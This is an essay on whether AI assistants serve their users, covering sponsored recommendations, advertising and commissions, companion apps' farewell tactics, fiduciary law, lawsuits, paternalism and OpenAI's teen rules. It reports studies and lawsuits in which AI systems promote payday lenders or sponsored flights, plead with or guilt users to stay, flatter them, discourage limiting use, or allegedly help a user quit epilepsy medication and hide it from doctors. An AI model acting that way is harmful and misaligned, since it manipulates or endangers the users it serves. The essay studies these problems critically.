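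Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. Their first attempt put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 4.7 per cent, because the model judging the answers kept running out of space before giving a verdict. After they fixed this and other faults, they found that the open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent for the open models and from 53 per cent to zero for the two OpenAI models.

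That is an easy remedy for flights, at least for people who know to ask, because prices and departure times fit in a table. It doesn't help with products that nobody should recommend at all. When a customer described money troubles and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, the open models mentioned one in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of a lender, even a warning, but a check of 30 replies suggested that few were warnings.

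People may not notice such promotion on their own. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports a user study of adverts placed in a chatbot's answers. Participants mostly began to view the adverts negatively only after the questionnaire started asking about products. Some then said that sponsorship might take priority over a good answer, and several tried to make the chatbot stop advertising.

### Who sells advertising, and under what rules

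OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* ("Testing ads in ChatGPT", 2026), only adults on the Free and Go plans see adverts, which are labelled and appear separately from the answer. OpenAI says that adverts don't influence answers, that advertisers can't read chats, and that adverts won't appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. People on the Free plan can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

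These rules keep the sponsor out of the answer, so they forbid what Wu and colleagues tested. They don't remove the incentive to increase the number of conversations that adverts can appear beside. According to MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*, OpenAI's principles also rule out optimising for engagement, but outsiders can't easily check whether it follows this one. In March, OpenAI said adverts hadn't affected its measures of users' trust. This is mildly reassuring, but the company did the measuring, and Ruth's trust wouldn't fall after the hotel booking either if she never learned about the commission.

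OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, with over a billion people using ChatGPT each week. That is less than a dollar a year per user, which leaves plenty of room to try to earn more. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model now infers what users intend over several turns of conversation and runs the auction for the advertising space. OpenAI has also begun testing business-sponsored AI agents with some American advertisers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads globally*. People who talk to these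 agents need to know that they are dealing with a seller.

Other companies also mostly label adverts and keep them apart from answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Microsoft does this in Copilot. Google says adverts can appear above or below AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in some markets inside them. Meta AI helps people shop. Meta announced in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with the assistant to choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, so an assistant can earn advertising money without showing adverts itself.

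Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. It argued that even adverts kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to get people to spend more time with Claude. The promise covers only advertising, and Anthropic still has the incentives that come with earning money from subscriptions and usage fees.

Commissions are harder to see than adverts. When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged sellers a fee on each purchase. The company said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they used the checkout. OpenAI said this was for the buyer's convenience, which may be true, but it also favoured the sellers who paid. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* suggests that users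 ask whether anyone can audit how an assistant makes money from them. An audit could show how often the buyer's convenience conflicts with OpenAI's income.

### What companion apps say when people leave

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, earn money mostly from subscriptions, extras and adverts, so their makers have more reason than most companies to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with an app and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times with each of six popular apps.

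Two coders judged that 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps were attempts to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at a secret, pleaded, or described physically stopping the user. The sixth app, Flourish, never used any of these tactics. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) and sold no extras. This fits the idea that income shapes an app's behaviour, but a single app can't prove it. The audit also can't show that anyone designed these replies, since a model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce them without being told to.

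In three other collections of conversations, only 12 to 23 per cent included a farewell to the chatbot. If farewells were as common on the five apps, about 4 to 9 per cent of all conversations there would include one of these tactics.

The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot then gave one of six replies, and people could leave or go on talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a blander goodbye, from a fictional company's app and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

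| Reply to the goodbye | Time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

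Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. They stayed because they were curious or wrote back because they were angry, not because they were enjoying the conversation more. Three quarters of those who replied said again that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, as they would be with a person. The extra time was less than a minute and a half, which matters little once but could add up for someone who uses the app every night.

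Cruder tactics damaged trust more. Pleading and grabbing made people much keener to quit and to warn others. The promise of one more thing kept people longest, and although readers saw it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, it made them no keener to quit. They were reacting to a few lines about an invented company, and real users might tire of the tactic after a month. But if the result holds, a company that tracked only who left would learn to stop the pleading and continue promising one more thing.

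### Can customers keep a provider loyal?

The hotel example also shows why a provider might treat Ruth well. If her future business were worth £1,500 instead of £150, booking the worse hotel would be profitable only if the chance of losing her was below 1.6 per cent. Even if Ruth noticed nothing, a journalist or a rival could run the same request a hundred times and publish the result, and the company would then lose many customers at once. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. Anthropic's promise about adverts is also a way of attracting customers, which suggests companies expect some people to choose an assistant for its loyalty.

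This argument works well for harms that outsiders can see. Anyone can compare two hotels, but it is much harder to show that seven months of soothing answers served a provider rather than its user. Ruth will also find it harder to leave the assistant as its memory of her grows. Privacy International adds that companies that make phone operating systems can give their own assistants better access to people's apps and data than they give rivals.

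Competition can also make things worse if customers want something that is bad for them in the long run. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many do when they let people choose between assistants. If Ruth would leave a candid assistant for a flattering one, then a company that depends on keeping her will flatter her, whether she gives it money or attention. A charity trying to reach as many people as possible would face the same temptation. Banning adverts and commissions would bring the provider's interests closer to Ruth's, but it wouldn't change what she wants to hear.

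### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers face similar temptations, and the law doesn't rely on their clients to detect every betrayal. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries". Like a doctor, such a company knows a great deal about people who can't see how it works and have to trust it. Balkin thinks it should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor owes. It could still sell advertising, but not win people's trust and then use what it knows against them.

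Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner applied the idea to AI systems in 2020 under the name "AI loyalty". They observed that an assistant can seem to work for its user while working for a seller, and argued that designers should consider loyalty from the start and disclose any conflict of interest. Lange makes a related argument for fiduciary duties.

Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* calls on policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company. If the assistant told Ruth about the £24, she could look for another hotel herself. But she asked the assistant so that she wouldn't have to, and people who see the same notice on every booking tend to stop reading it. A duty of loyalty would require the assistant to book the quiet hotel whether or not she read the notice.

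The best-known objection to Balkin's proposal comes from Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen. In 2019, they argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, so if the company makes its money in ways that harm users, the directors can't be loyal to both. They feared that the proposal would make such companies look trustworthy without changing their business, and they preferred to change the business itself.

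Balkin replies that duties to shareholders have never entitled directors to break the law. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to seek profit within that limit, as they already do with rules on pollution or wages. This answers the legal objection, but companies would still be tempted to put profit ahead of users, and somebody would have to catch the breaches. The duty is therefore most useful when it forbids something specific that an investigator can find in the accounts, such as taking a larger commission for the worse of two hotels. A general duty to act in Ruth's interests would be much harder to enforce.

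Some providers have voluntarily taken a partial step. Anthropic and, since October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. But both are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so Ruth has no claim.

Another objection is that nobody understands these models well enough to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum's opinion piece *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that, if so, that is a reason not to deploy them. This goes too far, since no firm can guarantee the loyalty of its human staff either. But a company can refuse commissions, or test which hotels its model recommends, without understanding the model.

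### The law and the lawsuits

No general duty of this kind applied to AI assistants in the United States or the European Union when the first of these rules took effect. The American FTC Act already covers part of the hotel case because it bans deceptive business practices. Wu and colleagues note that these can include presenting a ranking as objective while hiding that it depends on payment.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that distort decisions in this way by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Hinting at a secret when someone says goodbye may well be manipulative, but it would be hard to show that keeping the person talking for an extra minute and a half causes significant harm.

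California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise mistake it for a person, and have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must remind users they know to be children to take a break every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would have restricted reward techniques that encourage excessive use, but legislators dropped that part. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

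Users and their families have also sued AI companies. The San Francisco Standard's *Family blames Sam Altman, ChatGPT for teen son's suicide* (2025) reports the case of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week so that it could release GPT-4o a day before a Google launch. If that is true, competition worked against users. OpenAI said that ChatGPT directs people to crisis helplines and that the company was working to improve its safeguards. Business Standard reports that OpenAI denied responsibility. Último Segundo's *Família processa OpenAI após IA mandar jovem parar tratamento* (2026) reports that an earlier suit, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, ended in a settlement with Character.AI and Google. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI,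 alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking medical care before a life-threatening blood clot.

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February. She had been about to lose her job at Amazon and feared that her medication was affecting her speech in interviews. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, the complaint says that ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision but then drew up a plan to take her off the drug in about 25 days. The complaint also says that ChatGPT advised her to hide this from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that she raised concerns about the plan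 at least 158 times.

These claims are unproven. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which doesn't establish that ChatGPT was responsible. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that ChatGPT should not replace professional care and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. It removed GPT-4o, the model Wan used, from ChatGPT the day after her estimated death, as it had announced two weeks earlier.

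Wan's family also alleges that OpenAI enforced its limits on reproducing copyrighted text more strictly than its limits on medical advice. That would be a kind of conflict of interest, since publishers can sue more easily than most users. But the published accounts of the suit describe no advertiser or commission. According to the family, Wan wanted to stop taking the drug and the assistant helped her, so a provider that earned nothing from her could have done the same harm.

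## Is it paternalistic for an assistant to look past what a user asks for?

Wan's parents complain that ChatGPT helped their daughter do what she wanted. If it had refused, she might have objected that a machine was overruling an adult about her own medicine. Philosophers have argued for more than 150 years about whether it is wrong to overrule adults for their own good.

John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may force an adult to do something, or stop her from doing it, only to prevent harm to others and never just for her own good. He did allow them to reason with her, persuade her and even plead with her, so an assistant can do a lot without breaking his rule.

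In his early 1970s essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against interfering with adults for their own good. The first is that adults usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else does, and care more about them. Since people sometimes misjudge their interests, this supports only a presumption against interfering. The second is that choosing for oneself is good whatever one chooses, which explains why Mill's ban on such interference has no exceptions for adults of sound mind.

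### What counts as paternalism

Dworkin later gave a stricter definition in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*. You treat someone paternalistically if you interfere with their liberty or autonomy without their consent and only because you think it will be good for them.

By this definition, a provider that refuses medical questions because it fears lawsuits isn't being paternalistic, though its users may be no better off for that. But comforting someone with a lie can be paternalistic, because deceiving her for her own good is a clear case of interference. A standard example is a doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis to spare the patient. A provider would be doing much the same if it had its assistant tell Ruth that Paul still cares, whatever his messages suggested, because it thought she couldn't bear the doubt.

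Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure a choice is informed and voluntary. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows.

Philosophers also distinguish mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If Ruth wants to know where she stands with Paul, rereading his texts is a poor way to find out, and a weak paternalist could correct that. If she would really rather have a calm evening than know the truth, only a strong paternalist would interfere.

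It also matters whether an assistant steers or refuses. Steering makes Ruth more likely to choose one option but leaves her free to choose the other, while refusing takes away an option, at least with this assistant.

| What the assistant does | In Ruth's case | Steering or refusing? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an unasked fact | It reads the messages, then mentions that short texts are weak evidence of feelings | Steering | Hardly ever, if the facts aren't slanted |
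| Voices doubt | It says that one more reading probably won't settle the question | Steering | No, if it gives its reasons and then helps |
| Asks about goals | It asks whether she wants to calm down or find out where she stands | Steering | Soft at most, like the check at the bridge |
| Proposes a pause | It suggests leaving the messages until morning | Steering if she can carry on, a short refusal if she can't | Soft if the wait only gives her time to think |
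| Declines | It won't interpret Paul's messages any more | Refusing | Hard if she understands the risk and still wants the help |

Even declining Ruth's request may not be paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, since she can still show the messages to her sister or to another assistant. Similarly, a bookshop that won't stock a novel hasn't banned it. But this defence weakens as her assistant gets harder to replace, and it fails if every large provider declines the same requests.

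### The case against looking past the request

The most obvious objection is that the provider doesn't know what is good for Ruth. Mill thought people who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which are "as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases". An assistant has an advantage over Mill's officials if it has a record of every time she has asked, but that record doesn't show what the habit means to her.

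Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people keep asking an assistant about their partners, and the habit harms 100,000 of them. A detector that classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly would flag 90,000 people whom the habit harms and 90,000 whom it doesn't. The people in the second group lose a few seconds if the assistant only adds a sentence about the habit, but if it declines to help, they lose something they had good reason to want.

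Dworkin says of paternalistic laws that it is better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. Taken literally, this would require at least ten out of eleven interventions to be right, and only half of those based on the detector would be. An assistant's refusal restricts people much less than a law does, so the standard can be lower. But an assistant should still need much better evidence to refuse a request than to voice a doubt.

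The provider also has its own interests. It can say a feature is for users' benefit when the feature mainly saves computing or keeps people subscribed, and users can't easily check. Even when training by Williams and colleagues led models to give harmful advice, the models nearly always justified it as being for the user's good.

Scale adds to the problem, since a provider that misjudges what is good for people does so for millions at once. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) note in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that companies had typically aligned models using feedback from fewer than 100 people, under guidelines written by a few developers. They see letting users adapt a model to themselves as one remedy that would give people more control, but warn that it could also make them more dependent.

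An assistant that looks past a request may also weaken the user's judgement, which it is supposed to protect. Mill compared mental powers to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. Sharma and colleagues argue that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgements for the user's risks disempowering them "however well-intentioned". On this view, an assistant that told Ruth to put honesty before peace of mind could disempower her as much as one that told her Paul was devoted.

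I would accept that claim about verdicts on how she should live, but it isn't a reason to avoid telling her that texts are weak evidence. Sharma and colleagues include accurate beliefs in what they mean by empowerment. They also don't object to all deference, since adults sometimes choose to hand over authority and may be acting on their own values when they do.

These objections mostly rest on predictions of bad results. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes another objection, that paternalism violates a right of autonomy even when the results are good. If Ruth has such a right, a provider would be wrong to overrule her even if it became an excellent judge of her interests.

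### Every design steers

A common reply is that no assistant can be neutral. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the same point about cafeterias. The food has to go somewhere, and customers take more of whatever is at eye level, so the manager might as well put the healthy dishes there. Thaler and Sunstein call this a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that predictably affects what people do without removing any options or significantly changing their financial incentives. Enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out is another example.

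Ruth's assistant also has to choose how to answer. Opening with the kindest reading of Paul's message steers her towards comfort, while opening with a question about her goals steers her towards the talk. The choice isn't neutral just because it was left to whatever raters happened to prefer.

This shows that an assistant can't avoid influencing people by doing as they ask. It doesn't show which way to steer them, and it doesn't support refusing. Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to serve the goals people already have, but Ruth's goals are in doubt. Some nudges also rely on bad reasoning, such as the tendency to stick with the existing option, and some work without people noticing.

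An assistant can answer part of that complaint by being open about its reasons. A study of end-of-life care found that telling people about a default and the reason for it didn't weaken its effect. An assistant could likewise say, "I'm suggesting you wait because you've told me these late-night readings make you feel worse." If the suggestion works only when the user doesn't know the reason for it, the assistant shouldn't make it.

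### Friends who tell the truth

Anderson and colleagues point out that people trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things. This is a good defence of the top rows of the table. A friend who tells Ruth that she is avoiding the conversation leaves the decision to her and treats her as someone who can cope with the truth.

The comparison is less helpful for anything stronger. Anderson and colleagues also mention parents who refuse their children sweets, but Ruth isn't a child. A friend may know Paul, and risks the friendship by speaking up. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues observe in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) that an assistant isn't vulnerable to a user's disappointment or anger in the way a person is. It can imitate concern, but if caring involves feeling, an assistant without feelings can't care about her. It has to earn the right to be blunt in another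 way, such as being accurate and open about its reasons.

### When Sunday's Ruth and Tuesday's Ruth disagree

People also ask for limits on themselves. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want that craving not to make him take it. Ruth may want reassurance tonight and wish she didn't. An assistant that helps her resist opposes one of her desires to help her act on another.

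The economist Thomas Schelling collected ways people hold themselves to such wishes. At one clinic in Denver, people addicted to cocaine could leave a letter confessing their drug use, which the clinic would mail if they failed a drug test. Jon Elster made Odysseus the best-known example. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later asked them to untie him. Dworkin thinks the crew were fairly well justified in obeying the first order, because Odysseus gave it to guard against this change of mind.

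Suppose Ruth tells her assistant on Sunday not to interpret Paul's messages for her after ten at night, but at midnight on Tuesday she asks it to. Why should the assistant follow her earlier instruction instead of her current request?

A person's earlier request shouldn't override a later one just because it came first. One of Schelling's examples is a woman who asks her doctor not to give her an anaesthetic during labour, then begs for one. She was calmer when she made the first request, but when she made the second she knew how much labour hurt. Second-order desires, or desires about what to desire, shouldn't automatically take priority either, since a person can want to be rid of a harmless desire out of shame.

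In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judging someone by a standard within her own outlook, including her "true" or "ideal" self, from judging her by an outside standard. Holding Ruth to her own instruction is internal, while telling her that relationships matter more than calm is external unless she agrees. That is a reason to prefer her instruction to the provider's opinion. But her wish on Tuesday is also part of her outlook, so the distinction doesn't tell us whether to follow that wish or her instruction.

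Odysseus is an easy case because the song gave him no new reason to steer for the rocks, and his crew could untie him as soon as the ship had passed. Ruth's instruction is most like his if the only change by Tuesday is that she feels anxious. If she writes that Paul has just gone into hospital, she has a reason she couldn't have considered on Sunday, and the assistant should help her.

The assistant won't always know a new reason from an excuse, which is another argument for letting her withdraw the instruction after a short wait. If the assistant has misjudged her, the wait does her little harm. An instruction she gave a year ago should count for much less, because she may have since changed her mind for good reasons.

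### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

Unlike Ruth, who asked for the limit, ChatGPT users did not ask OpenAI to limit their choice of models. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. It also reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

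OpenAI had listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, and some protesters thought the company was deciding what was good for them. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches a plate away and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

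The protesters had a reasonable case. They had used the model for months and knew what they valued in it, and many were paying customers. Some had built their work around it, and one called losing it without notice a huge blow to a creative business. About 13 per cent of the posts mentioned this kind of reliance, and about 27 per cent expressed attachment. Someone who loses a source of comfort without warning has lost something real, even if others think the comfort was unwise. OpenAI was also tactless in having GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5.

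There were also reasons for concern about GPT-4o. An April 2025 update had made the model flattering, and a researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) warned that a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. That may be true of some users, but it is a poor answer to the protest because it would treat any user's objection as evidence for the warning.

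Neither side can use these posts to settle whether GPT-4o was good for people. The posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts, and people write such posts for an audience. Wu collected 61,846 posts, but all of them used the protesters' hashtag, so users who were indifferent or relieved hardly appear.

By Dworkin's definition, retiring the model was barely paternalistic. A company that stops offering a product doesn't forbid anything, and OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as a technical advance. The protesters' best complaint about August is that they had no time to adjust, and the notice in February partly addressed that. Switching models mid-conversation is closer to paternalism, because a user who had chosen one model got another, apparently for her protection. Dworkin thinks lawmakers should always use the least restrictive means that works. By that standard, the system should have asked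 the user before switching, except in an emergency.

### Minimal conditions for a relationship with an assistant

Manzini and colleagues list the creation of practical dependence without enough commitment to users' needs among the risks of assistants. They don't try to describe an ideal relationship. They look for minimal requirements and leave people free to decide what else they want from an assistant. They take four values from ethical thinking about relationships between people:

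- **Benefit.** The relationship needn't help every time, but there is a case against it if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits.
- **Flourishing.** It leaves people room to develop into who they want to be. This covers its long-term effects on a person's life as a whole.
- **Autonomy.** People act on motives of their own. Where the relationship needs their consent, they must be able to give it, give it freely, and know the relevant facts.
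- **Care.** The stronger party pays attention to the weaker one's needs and doesn't exploit its power. This duty falls largely on the developer.

Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never deliberately design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance by having them claim they missed the user. They also doubt that accepting the terms of use is enough to count as consent, because people often don't read them and can't foresee how they will use an assistant a year later. Providers therefore have to ask for consent again as the relationship changes.

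Their approach allows for candour without requiring it. They don't think everyone should have to use an assistant for self-improvement, but they worry that developers will build only assistants that flatter. The list's weakness is that it doesn't rank the values. If Ruth freely chooses comfort every night, autonomy seems to favour giving it to her, while flourishing seems to count against it. They also acknowledge drawing on Western traditions, so people elsewhere might set different minimums.

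### Children, emergencies and other people

Mill did not intend his principle to protect children from interference. Dworkin explains that children may not yet understand their interests or be able to delay gratification, so a parent can restrict them in the hope that they will later see why. An AI provider isn't a parent, but it can set stricter defaults for children and let parents adjust them. A 16-year-old should have more say than an 8-year-old, though an assistant may have to guess the user's age.

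Emergencies also justify more interference. Dworkin argues that sensible people would agree in advance to some protection against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, especially those they might make in great fear or depression. For someone considering suicide, he suggests an enforced wait and imagines a board that would have to talk with the person but couldn't forbid anything. An assistant can do something similar by putting safety first and urging the person to contact someone who can help immediately.

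Stopping epilepsy medication can cause dangerous and irreversible harm, so an assistant should decline to write a plan that bypasses the patient's doctors. It could still explain the danger and help her prepare to ask them for a different drug. If Wan raised concerns as often as the complaint says, she was far from sure of her choice, and even a soft paternalist would have wanted to slow things down.

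Paternalism concerns the user's own good, so an assistant isn't being paternalistic when it looks past a request to protect someone else. If Ruth asks for help getting into Paul's phone, the assistant should decline for Paul's sake. In a milder and more common case, she asks who was to blame for a quarrel with him. The answer affects how she will treat Paul, so the assistant has a reason to mention his side whether or not that is good for her.

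### What if people choose flattery?

Anderson and colleagues propose to avoid paternalism by letting users opt in to an assistant that aims at their long-term wellbeing. This answers the objection about consent for users who opt in, provided they can opt out again. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose, more than half picked the flattering assistant. The people who would gain most from a candid assistant may be the least likely to ask for one. Anderson and colleagues admit that labels and defaults would still steer people, and the provider has to choose a default for users who never open the settings.

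People who prefer flattery haven't necessarily agreed to its effects. Nobody had told the participants that the pleasant assistant might leave them less satisfied with their friends. A soft paternalist would tell them what is known and let them choose again. If they still wanted the agreeable assistant, she would respect their choice, at least if it was unlikely to harm anyone else.

But someone who chooses a gentle assistant hasn't agreed to be deceived. If Ruth asks for the kindest possible reading of "sleep well x", the assistant can give it to her and tell her that it's the kindest reading.

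## How could an assistant be built to serve long-term interests?

The simplest way to get an assistant to admit that it is giving the kindest reading is to write a rule requiring it to. OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT in the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. A company can have the assistant read such rules before each conversation, or train it on them. In constitutional AI, a common training method, a model criticises its own draft answers against written principles, and the company uses the results as training data.

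Writing rules costs much less than running a study that follows thousands of people for months. Outsiders can also read the rules and check whether the assistant follows them, as an American non-profit did in 2026 with OpenAI's rules for teenagers.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, instructions and filters for accounts that it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. An updated section of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the announcement pointed to, says that with under-18s the assistant "should take extra care not to initiate relational framing", such as calling itself their friend, and shouldn't claim to be conscious. The announcement added that ChatGPT should not "encourage emotional dependence".

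Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares the product before and after the launch. The non-profit tested teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then put the same prompts to similar accounts in late August and September. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

The rule about friendship had little visible effect. Most answers to the testers' 168 prompts, on matters such as hobbies, crushes and friends, were much the same after the launch. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied in both rounds, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested telling a trusted adult when a tester described a threat from another person, but rarely when the possible problem was the user's attachment to ChatGPT. It refused all the romantic and sexual role-play in that set of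 tests, but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as if it were the tester's partner. The safeguards apparently catch an explicit request more easily than a relationship that develops through innocent-looking requests.

Three child psychiatrists picked out 201 mental-health prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The table shows how ChatGPT answered them on a 13-year-old's account.

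| Share of answers that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Asked the user a question | Nearly all | 13% |

The clinicians who reviewed the answers thought much of the advice was sound, and some of it better than before. But ChatGPT had almost stopped asking questions a doctor would want answered before deciding how urgent the matter was, such as whether the user felt faint at that moment.

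The homework rules were also easy to get around. ChatGPT has a Study mode that offers hints, and parents can schedule hours when new chats start in it, but a teenager can leave it by deleting one word from the message box. Testers asked for a finished assignment in 80 runs with Study mode off. ChatGPT suggested Study mode in 91 per cent of these runs, but it completed the assignment in all of them, compared with about 80 per cent before the launch. The testers always wanted the finished work, so the results show what ChatGPT permits but not how many real pupils would accept the suggestion.

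OpenAI disputes the test, mainly the part about alerts to parents. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on them for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that most of this testing might have ended "before activation of parental controls was complete". Alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked. OpenAI also thought a technical fault might have delayed the alerts, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

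Common Sense Media replies that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. It had checked with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were live, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. Common Sense Media's institute for AI safety gets part of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, so it had no obvious financial reason to be harsh. The dispute over alerts is hard for outsiders to settle, but the answers about friendship and homework don't depend on when anyone linked an account.

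Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the difference came from the teen mode. The testers also didn't measure how often their scores agreed.

A rule can be too vague for a model to follow, even if the model reliably follows clear ones. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a student asking an assistant that has been told to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers does a bit of both. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which to do, so the model does whatever its training makes most likely. If the company adds "but be safe" after something goes wrong, it can't predict how the two instructions will interact.

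### A concierge, a collaborator or a coach

It would be clearer what counts as helpful if users said what kind of help they wanted. Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing, while keeping the ordinary assistant available for everything else. Users who opt in choose among three roles. The table shows how these apply to the evening when Ruth pastes in "sleep well x".

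| Role | What she asks of it | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Do it | It gives her the kind reading she asked for, and says that this is what it is. |
| Collaborator | Think with me | It goes through what the text could mean, then asks what would settle the question. |
| Coach | Challenge me when it matters | It says she has asked this many times since April, and offers to rehearse the talk with her. |

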